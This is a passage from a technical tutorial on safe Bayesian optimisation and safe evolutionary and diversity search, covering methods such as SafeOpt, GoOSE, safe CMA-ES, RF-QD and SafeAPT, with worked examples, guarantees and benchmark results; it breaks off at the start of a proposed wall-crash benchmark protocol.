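Suppose a search has tried $n$ candidates and measured the scores $y$, with noise of variance $\eta^2$. If the user's starting guess for every score is zero, the model predicts the score of any candidate $x$ with mean and variance

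$$\mu_n(x)=k_n(x)^{\top}(K_n+\eta^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_n^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_n(x)^{\top}(K_n+\eta^2 I)^{-1}k_n(x).$$

Here $k_n(x)$ lists the covariances between $x$ and the candidates already tried, $K_n$ is the table of covariances among those candidates, and $I$ is the identity matrix. After a single noise-free trial at $x_1$, and with a kernel for which $k(x,x)=1$, the formulas reduce to

$$\mu(x)=k(x,x_1)\,y_1,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=1-k(x,x_1)^2.$$

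Close to the trial, the prediction stays near the measured score. Far away, it returns to the starting guess with full uncertainty.

The confidence bounds lie a chosen number $\beta$ of standard deviations below and above the mean:

$$l_n(x)=\mu_n(x)-\beta\,\sigma_n(x),\qquad u_n(x)=\mu_n(x)+\beta\,\sigma_n(x).$$

With a threshold of 0, a candidate unlike anything tried so far has a lower bound of about $-\beta$, so it fails the safety test by default.

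### One round of SafeOpt

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, use a simplified SafeOpt that needs no Lipschitz bound. One round goes like this:

1. Compute $l_n$ and $u_n$ for every candidate from all the trials so far.
2. Mark as safe every candidate whose lower bound reaches the threshold $h$: $S_n=\{x: l_n(x)\ge h\}$.
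3. Find the potential maximisers, the safe candidates that could still be the best: $M_n=\{x\in S_n: u_n(x)\ge \max_{x'\in S_n} l_n(x')\}$.
4. Find the potential expanders $G_n$. For each safe candidate, pretend that a trial returned its upper bound, refit the model, and check whether any new candidate would become safe.
5. Evaluate the candidate in $M_n$ or $G_n$ with the widest interval $u_n(x)-l_n(x)$, and add the result to the data.

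The original version marks a candidate $x'$ as safe if $l_n(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$ for some $x$ already in the safe set. This is the Lipschitz rule with a lower bound in place of the exact score. In both versions, the objective is also the safety score.

Step 4 matters because a search that only looks for the best candidate can stop expanding too early. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, a simpler method that always tries the safe candidate with the highest upper bound. Safe-UCB sometimes stopped expanding because candidates just above the threshold never look promising, even when trying them would show that better ones are safe. An open-ended search without an objective can drop step 3 and keep only the expanders.

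### A worked round

Take the dial from the line example, with settings 0, 0.5, 1 and so on, a threshold of 0, and a seed at 0 that scores 2. Let the kernel be $k(x,x')=\exp(-(x-x')^2/8)$, so that the scores of settings one unit apart have a correlation of 0.88 and those of settings three units apart have a correlation of 0.32. Set $\beta=2$ and ignore noise.

At setting 1.5 the kernel value is 0.755. The predicted score is therefore $2\times 0.755=1.51$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.755^2}=0.656$. The lower bound is $1.51-2\times 0.656=0.20$, so the setting is safe to try. The same calculation gives the other bounds:

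| Setting | Bounds after the seed | Bounds after a trial at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 to 2.00 | 2.00 to 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 to 2.43 | 1.67 to 2.02 |
| 1 | 0.82 to 2.71 | 1.41 to 1.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 to 2.82 | 1.25 to 1.25 |
| 2 | −0.38 to 2.80 | 0.59 to 1.22 |
| 2.5 | −0.86 to 2.69 | −0.10 to 1.29 |

After the seed, the safe set runs from 0 to 1.5. All four settings are potential maximisers, because the highest lower bound is 2 and none of them has an upper bound below that. Setting 1.5 has the widest interval, so SafeOpt tries it and measures a score of 1.25.

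This result raises the lower bound at setting 2 from −0.38 to 0.59, so the setting joins the safe set. Setting 2.5 narrowly fails to qualify. Only 0 and 0.5 can still be the best setting, but a good result at 2 would show that 2.5 is safe, which makes 2 an expander. Setting 2 also has the widest interval of the safe settings, so SafeOpt tries it next.

### What SafeOpt guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove the following for the original version. Choose any accuracy $\varepsilon>0$ and any failure probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, both of these statements hold:

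- Every candidate that SafeOpt evaluates has a score of at least $h$.
- After a finite number of trials, which they bound, the safe candidate with the highest lower bound scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate in the reachable safe set, where that set allows for a measurement error of $\varepsilon$.

The proof makes these assumptions:

- There is at least one seed, and every seed is safe.
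- The set of candidates is finite.
- The score obeys a Lipschitz bound that the user knows.
- The score has a bounded norm in the function space that belongs to the kernel. The norm measures how large and how irregular a function is by the kernel's standards, and the user has to supply the bound $B$.
- The noise averages to zero whatever happened before, and it has a known limit.
- A trial does not change the conditions for later trials.

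The model's bounds hold for all candidates and all trials at once, so $1-\delta$ is a run-level confidence, even for a run without end. The user does not have to divide the risk among the trials. Instead, $\beta$ has to grow as the run goes on. For a single safety score, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* uses

$$\beta_n=B+4R\sqrt{\gamma_{n-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $R$ limits the noise and $\gamma_{n-1}$ is the most information that $n-1$ trials could give about the function. With $B=2$, $R=0.1$, $\gamma_{n-1}=8$ and $\delta=0.01$, this comes to about 3.5 standard deviations. The formula in the 2015 paper is far more cautious, and at the tenth trial it gives almost 900 for the same values. Such wide bounds would clear hardly anything beyond the seed.

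Experimenters therefore usually fix $\beta$ at 2 or 3. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* notes that a constant $\beta$ roughly limits the failure probability of each trial, not of the whole run, so most experiments test a less cautious algorithm than the one in the theorem. The same paper shows that the safety part of the guarantee still holds without the Lipschitz bound if $\beta_n$ follows the formula. Without that bound, it is harder to prove that the search explores the whole reachable safe set.

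Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions drawn from the kind of model it assumes, with 100 seeds for each. SafeOpt was very unlikely to evaluate a point below the threshold. In a test on film ratings, it very occasionally recommended a film that the user had rated below the threshold. Such an error is harmless for films, but even one would exceed a failure budget of zero.

### Flying a quadrotor

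Berkenkamp and colleagues ran the simplified version on a real drone, the small four-rotor Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. A controller with two adjustable gains had to move the drone by one metre, and its performance measure combined tracking error and control effort over five seconds. The seed was a poor but stable controller, and a controller counted as unsafe if it did significantly worse. The threshold had to be below the seed's performance to leave the seed some margin.

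The grid held 10,000 combinations of gains, some of them certain to crash the drone. In 30 flights with $\beta=2$, no controller fell below the threshold, and the search found gains that gave a smooth, fast response. The first few trials stayed close to the seed, later ones spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones refined the best gains. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with an unstable controller, in the corner of the grid where its uncertainty was greatest.

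Thirty safe flights are modest evidence that the risk is low. If each flight has the same independent chance of failure, we can conclude from them with 95% confidence only that this chance is below about 9.5%.

A later experiment in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* used a different controller and measured performance by position error alone. Performance was also the only safety score, so the search moved on to increasingly aggressive controllers. These amplified the measurement noise until the drone crashed and the experimenters stopped the run. Position error was the wrong safety score because it favoured the controllers that caused the crash.

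They fixed this by adding a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate. Their extended algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, predicts every safety score separately and marks a candidate as safe only if all its lower bounds pass. It then picks the maximiser or expander with the widest interval on any score. With the new limit, the search did not reach the dangerous controllers and instead found better-performing ones by increasing the damping.

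The same work also shows how to approach a harder task in stages. The drone first learned to fly a circle of one metre radius at 1 metre per second, within limits on tracking error and rotation. The experimenters then added speed as an input to the model, so that it could use data from slow flights to predict which controllers would be safe at slightly higher speeds. They raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second, beyond which the drone would have exceeded the limit on tracking error. An open-ended search could start under mild conditions, such as low motor power, and raise the power only when the model classifies some candidates as safe at the next level.

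### Continuous spaces and many parameters

SafeOpt checks every candidate on a grid. With 100 values for each parameter, two parameters give 10,000 candidates, and 40 parameters give $10^{80}$.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* needs neither a grid nor a Lipschitz bound. It chooses trials by how much they would reveal about the safety of other candidates. For a candidate $z$ that is unsafe with probability $p$ according to the model, the remaining doubt is the entropy

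$$H_n(z)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero when the question is settled and largest at $p=\tfrac12$. The value of a trial at $x$ is the largest expected drop in this doubt for any $z$:

$$\alpha(x)=\max_z\Big(H_n(z)-\mathbb{E}_y\big[H_{n+1}(z)\mid x,y\big]\Big),$$

where $y$ is the score that the trial might return. The algorithm computes a close approximation of $\alpha$ from a formula and evaluates the safe candidate with the highest value. If another safe candidate would reveal even more about the value of the optimum, the algorithm tries that one instead.

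This differs from SafeOpt, which picks the candidate with the most uncertain score. A candidate with a predicted score of 10, give or take 3, has an uncertain score but is almost certainly safe, so another trial of it reveals little about which candidates are unsafe. An open-ended search could use $\alpha$ by itself, because $\alpha$ does not involve the objective. The safety guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the whole run.

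*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) introduces SafeLineBO, an algorithm that handles many parameters by searching along one line at a time. It draws a line through the best candidate so far, runs SafeOpt on that line, moves to the best point it finds and draws another line. A single model of the whole space stores the data from all the lines.

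They used the method to tune the Swiss Free Electron Laser, a large X-ray source, with up to 40 parameters. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the laser had a higher pulse energy than with the experts' previous setting. The safe version kept the pulse energy above its lower limit throughout. The laser also has a limit on electron losses, but the monitors for it were unavailable, so the experiment did not test that constraint.

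SafeLineBO can miss candidates that SafeOpt would reach. Suppose the safe set is U-shaped, the search starts in one arm, and the best candidate is at the top of the other. A straight line from one arm to the other crosses the unsafe gap. The search would have to go around the bottom of the U through worse candidates, but it starts each new line from the best candidate so far. A search for variety could avoid this problem by starting its lines from any safe candidate it has tried.

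Line searches can also take hundreds or thousands of trials, which is too many for some machines. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, aim at problems with roughly 6 to 20 parameters, such as an electric motor whose three control loops have six gains. They assume that the score is approximately a sum of simple parts, each of which depends on one gain or a few. The simplest such kernel adds one term per gain:

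$$k(x,x')=\sum_{j} k_j(x_j,x'_j).$$

A trial then provides information about every other candidate with a similar value of any one gain, even if the remaining gains are very different. On the motor, SafeCtrlBO reached good settings in fewer trials than earlier safe methods and never broke the hard limit on the electrical signals.

The extra reach depends on the assumption. Suppose the seed scores 2, and raising either of two gains alone lowers the score by 0.5. A purely additive model predicts a score of 1 with both gains raised. If raising both makes the motor unstable, the model has no term for that combined effect. Wang and colleagues can include terms for pairs and larger groups of gains, but with each added term the search learns less from the same number of trials.

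SafeCtrlBO also avoids the computationally intensive search for expanders by trying the most uncertain candidate near the edge of the safe set. This shortcut matches the full search only under certain geometric conditions. When those conditions don't hold, the safe set may grow more slowly, but each trial must still pass the same safety test.

### Bounds from sampled functions

All the methods above need trustworthy confidence bounds, and SafeOpt's formula for them includes the norm bound $B$, which users can seldom work out. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, avoid it by sampling. The user describes what the unknown score might look like by choosing some basic shapes and a probability distribution for their weights. The shapes may include sudden jumps, which ordinary kernels represent badly. Before each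 trial the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws many random functions from this description and adjusts each to fit the data so far, allowing for random noise.
2. For every candidate, it takes the lowest and highest values among the sampled functions. Together these form a tube.
3. It marks a candidate as safe if the bottom of the tube is at or above the threshold, and then chooses among the safe candidates much as SafeOpt does.

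The number of samples needed depends on two tolerances. The first, $\nu$, is the accepted probability that the true function leaves the tube somewhere. The second, $\kappa$, is the accepted probability of drawing samples whose tube does not achieve $\nu$. In an example with 1,000 candidates, $\nu=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.001$, the basic formula requires 21,338 sampled functions. Only a few of them touch the edge of the tube, and a refined procedure that uses this fact built a tube from 674.

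Tokmak and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm has to balance upright. They tuned two control parameters over 20 trials, and the angles of the arm and the rod stayed within set limits in every trial.

Their theorem guarantees, for each trial separately, that with confidence at least $1-\kappa$ the chosen candidate is safe with probability at least $1-\nu$. The values used in the experiment permit a risk of about 10% per trial. If the risks were independent and as large as the theorem allows, the chance of at least one violation in 20 trials would be 88%. The pendulum experiment went much better than that, but the theorem did not guarantee that it would.

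A user can get a guarantee for the whole run by dividing the accepted risk among the trials. For a total risk of 1% over 20 trials, $\nu$ and $\kappa$ could each be 0.00025. The basic formula then requires more than eight million sampled functions for 1,000 candidates. Sampling more functions takes more computation but no extra trials. It also widens the tube around them, so fewer candidates qualify as safe.

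The guarantee also differs from SafeOpt's, which covers every function that meets its assumptions. Tokmak and colleagues assume that the true function comes from the same distribution as the samples, so their probabilities are only as accurate as the user's description of what the function might look like.

### GoOSE: checking another algorithm's proposals

SafeOpt spends many trials on the edge of the safe set, including parts that may not matter to the user. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, an algorithm that lets any existing search method propose candidates without considering safety. GoOSE then investigates the safety of only those candidates.

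GoOSE maintains two sets. The pessimistic set contains the candidates that are safe according to the lower bounds. The optimistic set contains those that further safe trials might still show to be safe. Starting from a set $S$ of safe candidates with a threshold of 0, one step of each calculation gives

$$p(S)=\{x:\ l(z)-L\,d(x,z)\ge 0\ \text{for some } z\in S\},$$
$$o(S)=\{x:\ u(z)-L\,d(x,z)-\varepsilon\ge 0\ \text{for some } z\in S\}.$$

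GoOSE repeats each step until the set stops growing. One round then goes as follows:

1. The search method proposes a candidate from the optimistic set.
2. If the proposal is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE evaluates it and returns the result to the search method.
3. If not, GoOSE tries other candidates that are already safe, choosing ones that could help to clear the proposal or a stepping stone on the way to it.
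4. After each of these trials it updates both sets. It stops when the proposal has entered the pessimistic set, and can go ahead, or has dropped out of the optimistic set, in which case the search method has to propose something else.

Suppose the dial has exact scores and a Lipschitz bound of 1, and the proposal is setting 3. The seed clears settings up to 2. GoOSE tries 2, which scores 1 and clears 3, so the proposal can go ahead. Now suppose the proposal is setting 4, which is catastrophic. GoOSE tries 2 and then 3, but 3 scores only 0.3, which is too low to clear 3.5. GoOSE therefore rejects setting 4 without trying it. It would also reject setting 6, which is safe but lies beyond the gap, because it rejects any setting it cannot show to be safe.

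Turchetta and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like those of SafeOpt, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate GoOSE evaluates during the whole run is safe. This holds no matter which rule GoOSE uses to choose the stepping stones. If the search method is deterministic given its observations, the proposals that GoOSE evaluates are the same ones the method would have made had it been given a suitable safe set at the start.

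In tests on random functions, GoOSE combined with an ordinary Bayesian optimiser found good candidates faster than SafeOpt did. Turchetta and colleagues also simulated a rover finding a safe path to a goal on real terrain maps of Mars without climbing steep slopes. The modelled rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the threshold at 25. GoOSE needed only 30% as many measurements to find a first path as their 2016 method, which explores without regard to the goal. These experiments used a constant $\beta$ of 3 and replaced the Lipschitz constant with the model's confidence bounds, so they too differ from the version in the theorem.

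### Novelty search as the proposer

GoOSE accepts proposals from any source, so novelty search could supply them. Turchetta and colleagues did not try this. The design below combines the two algorithms and has not been tested.

1. The user picks a set of controller parameters, a safety score and at least one safe seed, and fits a Gaussian process to the score as a function of the parameters.
2. Novelty search selects a parent from among the controllers that behaved most unusually and makes a mutated child. If the child is outside the optimistic set, the algorithm discards it and makes another.
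3. GoOSE investigates the child. If the child enters the pessimistic set, the robot runs it. If it drops out of the optimistic set, or has used up a fixed number of preparatory trials, the algorithm abandons it.
4. Every trial, including the preparatory ones, yields a safety score for the model and a description of behaviour for novelty search.

The safety guarantee carries over because the robot only runs controllers from the pessimistic set, whether the proposals come from random mutation or any other source. The preparatory trials are also useful, since any of them may reveal a new behaviour.

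Novelty is also measured by distance between behaviours, while the safety model uses distance between controller parameters. The combination works best where a small change in the parameters produces a large change in behaviour but only a small change in the safety score. A slightly different leg rhythm might turn a robot left instead of right while putting the same load on its motors. If every new behaviour requires distant parameters, most proposals will need long chains of preparatory trials.

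GoOSE might save fewer trials with novelty search than it did in the published tests. It saved them by not exploring parts of the safe set's edge that were irrelevant to the goal, but novelty search may eventually propose candidates near every part of the edge. The combined search could then explore about as much as SafeOpt does.

The size of the problem is a more serious obstacle. Kirschner and colleagues note that Gaussian process calculations become a limiting factor after a few thousand trials, and evolutionary searches often use many more. A neural-network controller can also have thousands of weights, far more than the laser's 40 parameters. A user could let novelty search vary only a few parameters of a fixed controller, such as the height, timing and force of each step. This would keep the model manageable but limit the behaviours the search can discover.

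## Screening offspring in evolutionary and diversity search

A user can add a screen to an evolutionary search without changing the rest of the search, instead of building it around a Gaussian process. The screen is a quick test that each child must pass before its trial.

### How good a screen has to be

Suppose a search produces $N$ children, a share $q$ of them is forbidden, and the screen wrongly passes a share $m$ of the forbidden ones. The expected number of forbidden evaluations is then

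$$N\,q\,m.$$

If a search produces 100,000 children, 5% of them forbidden, and its screen misses 1% of the forbidden ones, about 50 of the 5,000 forbidden children get through. If the misses are independent, the chance that none get through is about $e^{-50}$, or 2 in $10^{22}$. A screen that catches 99% of forbidden children is therefore inadequate for a failure budget of zero.

Keeping the expected number to 0.01, a risk of about 1% for the run, requires a miss rate of 2 in a million. It is also hard to show that a screen is this good. To be 95% confident, the user would have to test it on about 1.5 million forbidden candidates without a miss, and only a simulation could supply that many.

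Searches are easier to protect when they are shorter and use smaller mutations. With 600 children, 5% of them forbidden, the screen can miss at most 1 in 3,000 of the forbidden ones. If smaller mutations also reduce the forbidden share to 0.1%, it can miss up to 1 in 60. But smaller mutations keep children similar to their parents, which works against a search for variety.

### Rejecting children near past failures

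Hirotaka Kaji, Kokolo Ikeda and Hajime Kita proposed a screen called violation avoidance in 2009. Kim and colleagues, who later tested it, say it can be added to any evolutionary algorithm. Before testing a child, the algorithm finds the nearest candidate it has already tested. If that candidate was unsafe, the algorithm discards the child and makes another. The screen needs only yes/no safety labels, not a statistical model or a Lipschitz bound.

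Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024), in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, give the distance it uses as

$$d(x_{\text{new}},x_{\text{old}})=\frac{\lVert x_{\text{new}}-x_{\text{old}}\rVert}{w(x_{\text{old}})},$$

where the weight $w$ has one value for safe old candidates and another for unsafe ones. A lower weight for safe candidates makes them count as further away, so the screen rejects more children.

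On the dial from the earlier sections, for example, settings from 0 up to about 3.43 are safe, those between there and 5 are catastrophic, and those from 5 to 8 are safe again. The search has tried only the seed at 0, and a mutation produces setting 4. The nearest tested setting is the seed, which was safe, so the child passes the screen, and testing it breaks the robot.

After this failure, the screen with equal weights starts rejecting every setting above 2, because they are all closer to 4 than to 0. This includes the safe settings between 2 and 3.43 and from 5 to 8. Halving the weight of safe trials lowers the cut-off to 1.33, and doubling it raises the cut-off to 2.67. The cut-off also moves as the search tries more safe settings. After a safe trial at 2.9, the screen passes everything up to 3.45, which is slightly too high, so a child at 3.44 would cause a second failure.

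Violation avoidance needs failures to learn. It rejects nothing until a tested candidate fails, so a run with a failure budget of zero ends before the screen can help. A user could avoid this by entering known unsafe candidates at the start, for example from accident reports.

### When each failure costs a robot

*Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments* (Allmendinger and Knowles, 2011) studies searches that accept some losses. In its example, a laboratory has a fixed number of swallowable robot capsules for examining the gut and sends them new control software by radio. If the software destroys a capsule, the population shrinks by one for the rest of the run because the laboratory cannot replace it.

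They simulated this with candidates made of 50 bits. They drew 1,000 random candidates, started with the best 30, and treated anything worse than the 250th best as lethal, so about three quarters of random candidates would destroy their capsule. The table gives the average best score over 100 runs on their most rugged landscape, where the effect of each bit depends on many others:

| Algorithm | No lethal candidates | With lethal candidates |
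|---|---|---|
| Independent hill-climbers | 0.743 | 0.665 |
| Genetic algorithm, strong selection, one-bit mutations | 0.728 | 0.707 |
| The same with frequent crossover | 0.727 | 0.694 |
| Breeding only from the best candidate | 0.721 | 0.710 |
| Random sampling | 0.652 | 0.632 |

The hill-climbers, which explore independently, performed best when there were no lethal candidates but worst of the four evolutionary methods when there were. Their variety led to more children unlike any survivor, and more of these were lethal. Allmendinger and Knowles recommend strong selection, small fixed mutations and little or no crossover. With more ordinary settings, populations on such landscapes died out after about 25 of the planned 200 generations.

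None of these algorithms predicts whether a child is safe. They only reduce the share of dangerous children by staying close to what has worked, which limits losses but cannot prevent the first loss. Staying close also works against the purpose of novelty search. Allmendinger and Knowles proposed screening children by their similarity to tested ones, but left this for future work.

Lethal mutations can speed up evolution. Blavatska and Waclaw (2023), in *Evolutionary adaptation is facilitated by the presence of lethal genotypes*, simulated a population that could grow to about 1,000 organisms. On the largest rugged landscape they tested, the fittest type appeared about a thousand times sooner when 75% of births were lethal mutants than when none were. The deaths kept the population small, which weakened competition and let poorly adapted intermediate types survive long enough to produce the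 fittest one. However, these organisms replace their losses by breeding, whereas a laboratory that has lost its capsules has to stop.

### Moving children into a safe region

Uchida and colleagues start from CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws each generation from a normal distribution and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best children. Their version, safe CMA-ES, estimates a Lipschitz bound and moves risky children instead of discarding them. One generation goes like this:

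1. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the trials of the last five generations. It takes the steepest slope of the predicted safety score as its estimate $\hat L$ of the Lipschitz bound.
2. It draws a ball around each recent safe candidate, with a radius equal to the candidate's margin divided by $\hat L$. The balls together form the estimated safe region.
3. It draws a child from the normal distribution. If the child is outside every ball, the algorithm moves it in a straight line to the edge of the nearest one.
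4. It runs the children. If a share $\nu$ of them turns out to be unsafe, it multiplies a correction factor for $\hat L$ by $10^{\nu}$. After a generation without violations, it lowers the factor again, but never below 1.

Using only recent trials keeps the statistical model small. It holds at most 40 trials with five parameters and at most 60 with 20 parameters, however long the run. The algorithm also measures distance relative to the current shape of the normal distribution, so it can take longer steps in directions where the distribution is wide.

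On the dial with a bound of 1, the seed at 0 has a margin of 2, so the algorithm would move a child at 4 back to setting 2, which is safe. The risk is that the algorithm estimates the bound too low. The trials at 0 and 2 suggest a bound of only 0.5, the value that wrongly cleared setting 4 in the original example. Safe CMA-ES starts with a deliberately high estimate to guard against such errors, but it cannot detect a steep drop outside its data.

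Safe CMA-ES can therefore learn from safe trials alone if they return numeric scores. It uses failures only to correct an estimate that was too low. But it lacks SafeOpt's run-level guarantee, which assumes that the user knows the bound.

### How the screens performed in benchmarks

In 2022, Kim and colleagues compared violation avoidance with an evolutionary algorithm without a safety rule and with four Gaussian process methods. These were SafeOpt, the simpler Safe-UCB, and a modified version of each that does not use the Lipschitz constant. They ran each setting 20 times, and each run had 100 evaluations and started from 2 or 10 seeds.

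The experiments used two test functions with two parameters each. The sphere function has a single peak, and its threshold left only the best 5% of the space safe. The Styblinski–Tang function has four peaks. A lower threshold puts three of them in one safe region and isolates the fourth, while a higher threshold isolates all four.

When all the seeds were around the peak that is always isolated, no method reached the highest peak. This is expected of a method that respects the constraint, because the highest peak is outside its reachable safe set. When the seeds were divided between two other peaks, violation avoidance found the highest peak even when all the peaks were isolated, but it made unsafe evaluations before reaching it.

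On the sphere function, violation avoidance did about as well as the algorithm with no safety rule. Extra seeds made both evolutionary algorithms less safe, because the population size equaled the number of seeds and larger populations explored more. For the Gaussian process methods other than Safe-UCB, extra seeds improved the model and reduced the number of unsafe evaluations.

When Kim and colleagues set the failure budget to zero, only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB still converged efficiently on the sphere function. Both used a Lipschitz constant calculated from the true function, which a real user would not have.

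The same constant also limited the two methods on the Styblinski–Tang function, which is far steeper at the edges of the space than in the safe regions. The function changes by 244 per unit of distance at its steepest corner. With that bound, a seed with a margin of 20 guarantees safety only for candidates within 0.08 units, in a space 10 units wide, so the two methods hardly improved on their seeds. The modified versions did best, although modified SafeOpt tended to settle on a nearby peak. Violation avoidance usually failed early.

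Uchida and colleagues extended the comparison to 5 and 20 parameters, with 10 seeds and 50 runs per setting. In their first test, a candidate counted as unsafe if its objective value put it in the worse half of the space. In more than 75% of the runs with five parameters, safe CMA-ES evaluated no unsafe candidates. With 20 parameters, on two of the functions it evaluated some in the first generations, when it had little data for its estimate, but none after that.

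The second test put the best solution exactly on the safety boundary and allowed 50,000 or 200,000 evaluations, depending on the number of parameters. The median number of unsafe evaluations was zero on every function. The caution sometimes slowed the search, which needed almost twice as many evaluations on one function.

Safe CMA-ES did much better than violation avoidance, which hardly reduced the number of unsafe evaluations in the first test. Changing the weights in violation avoidance did not close the gap. With the most cautious weighting and 20 parameters, its search stopped because it could not produce enough acceptable children. Even so, safe CMA-ES does not meet a failure budget of zero. A median of zero unsafe evaluations means only that at least half of the runs had none, and up to a quarter of the five-parameter runs in the first test would have exceeded that budget.

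### Forbidden niches and walls

The screens described so far use a child's parameters and a safety score. In a diversity search, the danger may instead be a type of behaviour. Ecoffet and colleagues sketched two benchmarks for this case.

The first builds on the innovation engine that Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune described in 2015. The engine uses MAP-Elites to evolve images, and an image classifier scores every image in each of its categories, which serve as niches. The experimenter gives the search lists of desirable and forbidden niches. The search has to find high-scoring images for all the desirable niches without ever producing a high-scoring image for a forbidden one. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using relationships between the categories to choose parents. If "rifle" is forbidden, for example, the search might avoid breeding from images that resemble tools with long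 barrels.

The second benchmark, for novelty search, is simpler. The search has to find as many new robot controllers as possible without evaluating one that crashes into a wall.

In both cases the search normally learns a child's niche or path only by evaluating the child, so a screen has to predict it. This is easier in one respect in the first benchmark, which forbids only high scores. The search can evaluate an image with a moderate "rifle" score, treat the score as a warning, and stop breeding from that image. The robot gets a similar warning about a wall only if it measures how close it came, not just whether it crashed.

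A diversity search can also handle constraints without being safe. Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019), in *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, defined the niches by how badly a candidate violates each constraint. The resulting map shows the user how much performance a small violation would add. But the search fills the map by freely evaluating candidates that violate constraints, so it is suitable only where violations do no harm.

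### Predicting behaviour with a learned model

Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, introduce RF-QD, a diversity search for walking robots that predicts where a child will take the robot. A group of neural networks learns from past trials how the robot's position and posture change with each motor command. The search then works as follows:

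1. It runs a search like MAP-Elites inside the learned model, which produces many promising children without moving the robot.
2. For each child, it predicts where the robot would end up from its current position, and drops children that would take it too close to danger.
3. From the rest, it picks the child that promises the most novel behaviour, and the robot runs it.
4. If the robot leaves the safe area anyway, the search pauses and uses a known behaviour to bring it back.

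A test of RF-QD used a simulated six-legged robot in a safe circle with a radius of 2 metres. In 10,000 evaluations, the robot took an average of 1.0 steps outside the circle, compared with 908 with an ordinary diversity search and 1,039.5 with a search that used the learned model but no safety rule.

The ten runs averaged 1.0 steps outside, so they took ten in total. The reported standard deviation of 2.8 is possible only if at least eight of those came from a single run. At least seven of the ten runs therefore had no steps outside, which is more informative than the average for a user who can tolerate no failures.

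This is close to the wall-crash benchmark, but the search starts with unscreened random controllers. The safety rule checks only the robot's final position, so it could pass a child that hits a wall on the way. Lim and colleagues also tested rooms with up to 15 columns, but they report the quality and variety of the behaviours found there, not the number of collisions.

Later experiments on a real four-legged robot suggest that the screen alone was not enough to keep the robot in its permitted zone. In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, the full method ran about 600 evaluations in two hours. Without the recovery step, the robot left the zone after about 100 evaluations on average, and the screen delayed this only slightly compared with plain MAP-Elites. Recovery is possible because leaving the zone does no damage, so it would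 not help if the edge of the zone were a cliff.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Safe Shooting* (GuSS), also search inside a learned model, but they screen single actions instead of whole controllers. At every time step, GuSS uses MAP-Elites to find many small controllers and predicts what each would do over the next ten steps. It favors controllers predicted to stay out of the unsafe zone, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again. One version breeds only from controllers with no predicted violation, and another ranks controllers by reward and safety together.

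The tests of GuSS used two simulated tasks. In the first, a pendulum had to swing upright without passing through a forbidden range of angles. In the second, a two-part arm called an acrobot had to raise its tip as high as possible without going above a limit. The version that breeds only from safe controllers still spent 1.1% of the time in the acrobot's unsafe zone, or about two steps in each 200-step trial. The ranking version spent 1.42% of the time there, and plain MAP-Elites spent 25.6%. Early in training, when the model had little data, the rates for the two GuSS versions were higher, at 2.45% and 3.75%.

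Paolo and colleagues also tried a version of GuSS that replaces MAP-Elites with generating random action sequences and picking the safest. It was as safe as the original on the acrobot and slightly safer on the pendulum, so MAP-Elites itself was not what made GuSS safer. The random version did earn less reward on the acrobot.

*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) screens controllers from a map built in simulation before a real robot runs them. A Gaussian process starts from the simulated safety scores and corrects them after each real trial. The robot runs only controllers whose lower confidence bound on safety reaches the limit. In one task, a robot arm hits an ice hockey puck and must keep it at least 10 centimetres from the edge of the table. Each controller has 119 parameters, but the safety model uses only the two coordinates of where the puck should stop. This makes safety easier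 to model, as long as controllers with similar outcomes are similarly safe.

In eight runs of 15 trials on the real arm, the puck never came too close to the edge. If the trials were independent, these 120 trials show with 95% confidence that the risk per trial was below about 2.5%. In a simulated task, an arm had to reach a target without entering unsafe areas, and it broke this rule in five of 15 runs.

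The table compares searches with and without their safety methods. It compares RF-QD and GuSS with an ordinary diversity search, and SafeAPT with the same method without the learned safety model.

| Experiment | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-QD, simulated robot | Steps outside the circle in 10,000 evaluations | 908 | 1.0 |
| GuSS, pendulum | Time in the unsafe zone | 3.0% | 0.6% |
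| GuSS, acrobot | Time in the unsafe zone | 25.6% | 1.1% |
| SafeAPT, simulated hockey | Violations in 20 trials | 15.7 | 0.07 |
| SafeAPT, real hockey | Violations in 15 trials | 4.4 | 0 |

In the cases where some violations remained, the largest reduction was about 900-fold. The search with 100,000 children would need a 500,000-fold reduction, from 5,000 forbidden evaluations to an expected 0.01. SafeAPT had no violations on the real arm, but those runs were short, so far fewer dangerous candidates reached the screen.

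### A protocol for the two benchmarks

Ecoffet and colleagues left the details of their benchmarks open, and none of the experiments above follows either one exactly. The wall-crash benchmark could run like this:

1. Simulate a robot in a walled room, where crashes do no harm and are easy to count. Start every trial from the same spot, and count any contact with a wall during the trial as a crash.
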